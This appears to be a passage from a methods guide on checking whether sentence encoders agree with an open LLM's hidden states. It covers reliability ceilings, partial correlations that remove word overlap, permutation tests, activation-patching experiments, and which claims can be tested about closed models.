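| Compare the encoder with an open LLM's hidden states on a sample of the texts | Agreement is no better than chance |
| Estimate how high the agreement could be | The encoder falls far short |
| Remove the effects of word overlap, length and topic | Little agreement remains |
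| Repeat on a new kind of text | Agreement falls sharply |
| For a causal claim, change the LLM's activations | Its behaviour doesn't change as predicted |

A claim such as "Llama groups these complaints by product" can be tested because it names a model and a property. The sample should come from the study's own texts, and a few hundred are usually feasible, since the open LLM processes each text only once. The researcher should apply null calibration to the scores and use an LLM with random weights as a stricter baseline.

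The ceiling matters because no stand-in can match a measurement that doesn't match itself. A researcher could measure Llama's similarities twice, say with two equivalent prompts, and correlate the results. If the errors in the two measurements are independent and equally large, and the correlation between them is $r_{HH}$, then even a perfect stand-in would be expected to correlate with one measurement at no more than

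$$r_{\max}=\sqrt{r_{HH}}$$

A correlation of 0.64 between the two measurements gives a ceiling of 0.8. Another LLM is a more practical reference. The BERT correlation of 0.11 that Schiekiera and colleagues report looks much worse next to the 0.74 for the consensus of other LLMs.

Word overlap is the most likely source of misleading agreement. Take an invented example in which an encoder's similarities correlate with Llama's at 0.5 over many pairs of texts. The share of words that two texts have in common correlates with the encoder's similarities at 0.7 and with Llama's at 0.6. The partial correlation, which measures how the encoder and Llama agree once the linear effect of word overlap is removed from both, is

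$$r_{EH\cdot W}=\frac{r_{EH}-r_{EW}\,r_{HW}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{EW}^2)(1-r_{HW}^2)}}=\frac{0.5-0.7\times 0.6}{\sqrt{0.51\times 0.64}}\approx 0.14$$

where $E$ stands for the encoder, $H$ for the hidden states and $W$ for word overlap. Before the correction, the encoder accounts for 25% of the variation in Llama's similarities. Afterwards, it accounts for only 2% of what remains.

The ceiling, which is the correlation between the two LLMs, needs the same correction for word overlap. If Qwen's similarities correlate with Llama's at 0.7 and with word overlap at 0.6, the partial correlation between the two LLMs is $(0.7-0.36)/0.64\approx 0.53$. The encoder reaches 71% of the ceiling before the correction (0.5 out of 0.7) and 26% after it (0.14 out of 0.53).

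*The System Prompt Illusion* (2026) reports a correlation of −0.79 between the effective number of dimensions a model's representations use and how deeply system prompts change them. Holding magnitude constant changed the correlation to 0.17.

To control for several factors at once, a researcher can regress each set of similarities on word overlap, difference in length and whether the two texts share a topic, then correlate the two sets of residuals. If length has a nonlinear effect on the similarities, as it did in Liu and Shu's centered data, comparing only texts of similar length is safer than a linear correction.

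The ordinary p-value for such a correlation is far too small, because the pairs aren't independent. One hundred texts form 4,950 pairs. If those pairs were independent, a correlation of 0.14 would be about ten standard errors from zero. Shuffling whole texts instead of pairs gives a more realistic test.

Texts with similar meanings tend to share words, so using partial correlation to remove the effect of word overlap may also remove some real agreement about meaning. A crude measure of overlap may also miss some of the effect, for example by treating "close" and "closes" as unrelated words. Testing paraphrases with few words in common and near-copies with different meanings shows whether the agreement comes from shared meaning or shared words better than any formula does. If the researcher only wants to find texts that Llama represents similarly, for whatever reason, the uncorrected 0.5 is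 the relevant figure.

Kwon and colleagues' results show why the test on new material is necessary. Someone who validated BGE on harmful answers would have found a correlation of 0.67, yet BGE was worse than useless as a predictor for capital letters. Agreement between LLMs also varies with the texts. Potter and colleagues measured it on four datasets, and the scores from maths problems and Wikipedia articles matched less well than those from other pairs of datasets.

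A causal claim, such as that Llama refuses a request because it represents the request as dangerous, needs an experiment on Llama itself. *StateSwap* (2026) follows a reasonable sequence for this kind of experiment. It compares an LLM's hidden states under prompts to support answer options and prompts to eliminate them. It finds the middle layers where the two sets of states separate, and shuffles the labels to check that the separation is real, before swapping hidden states between prompts to measure the effect on the answers.

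To locate a cause, Nief and colleagues copied activations from a student with a learned animal preference into the original model, which had a different system prompt and no such preference. Copying the outputs of one component in the first half of the layers was enough to reproduce the preference at many token positions, though not at the last one before the answer. Such an experiment requires the LLM's own activations, which an encoder can't provide, although researchers can use an encoder to help choose the texts.

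### When the model is closed

A claim about a closed model's internal representations can't pass the second test, because the model's hidden states aren't available for comparison. Claims about its behaviour can still be tested. Gisler and colleagues had no access to the hidden states of GPT-4.1 nano, but they fine-tuned it through OpenAI's service and counted how often it named dolphins. This was enough to show that the training data had changed the model, though they left the internal mechanism open.

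An encoder can support several kinds of claim about a closed model:

- "GPT-4o gives similar answers to questions that this encoder places close together" is a claim about behaviour, and new questions can test it.
- "Embeddings of the questions predict which ones GPT-4o gets wrong" is a claim about prediction, which needs GPT-4o's recorded answers and a held-out test set.
- "GPT-4o's answers became more alike after the update" is a claim about outputs, provided the researcher controls for length and compares the change with the usual variation between repeated samples.

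None of this evidence is enough to show that GPT-4o represents these questions as similar. At most, a researcher can extrapolate by running the tests on several open LLMs, reporting how much the results vary between them, and stating that GPT-4o may resemble them. If the results differ between models, there is little basis for a guess about GPT-4o. Consistent results make the guess better founded, but the evidence still comes from the open models' hidden states, and the encoder adds only convenience.
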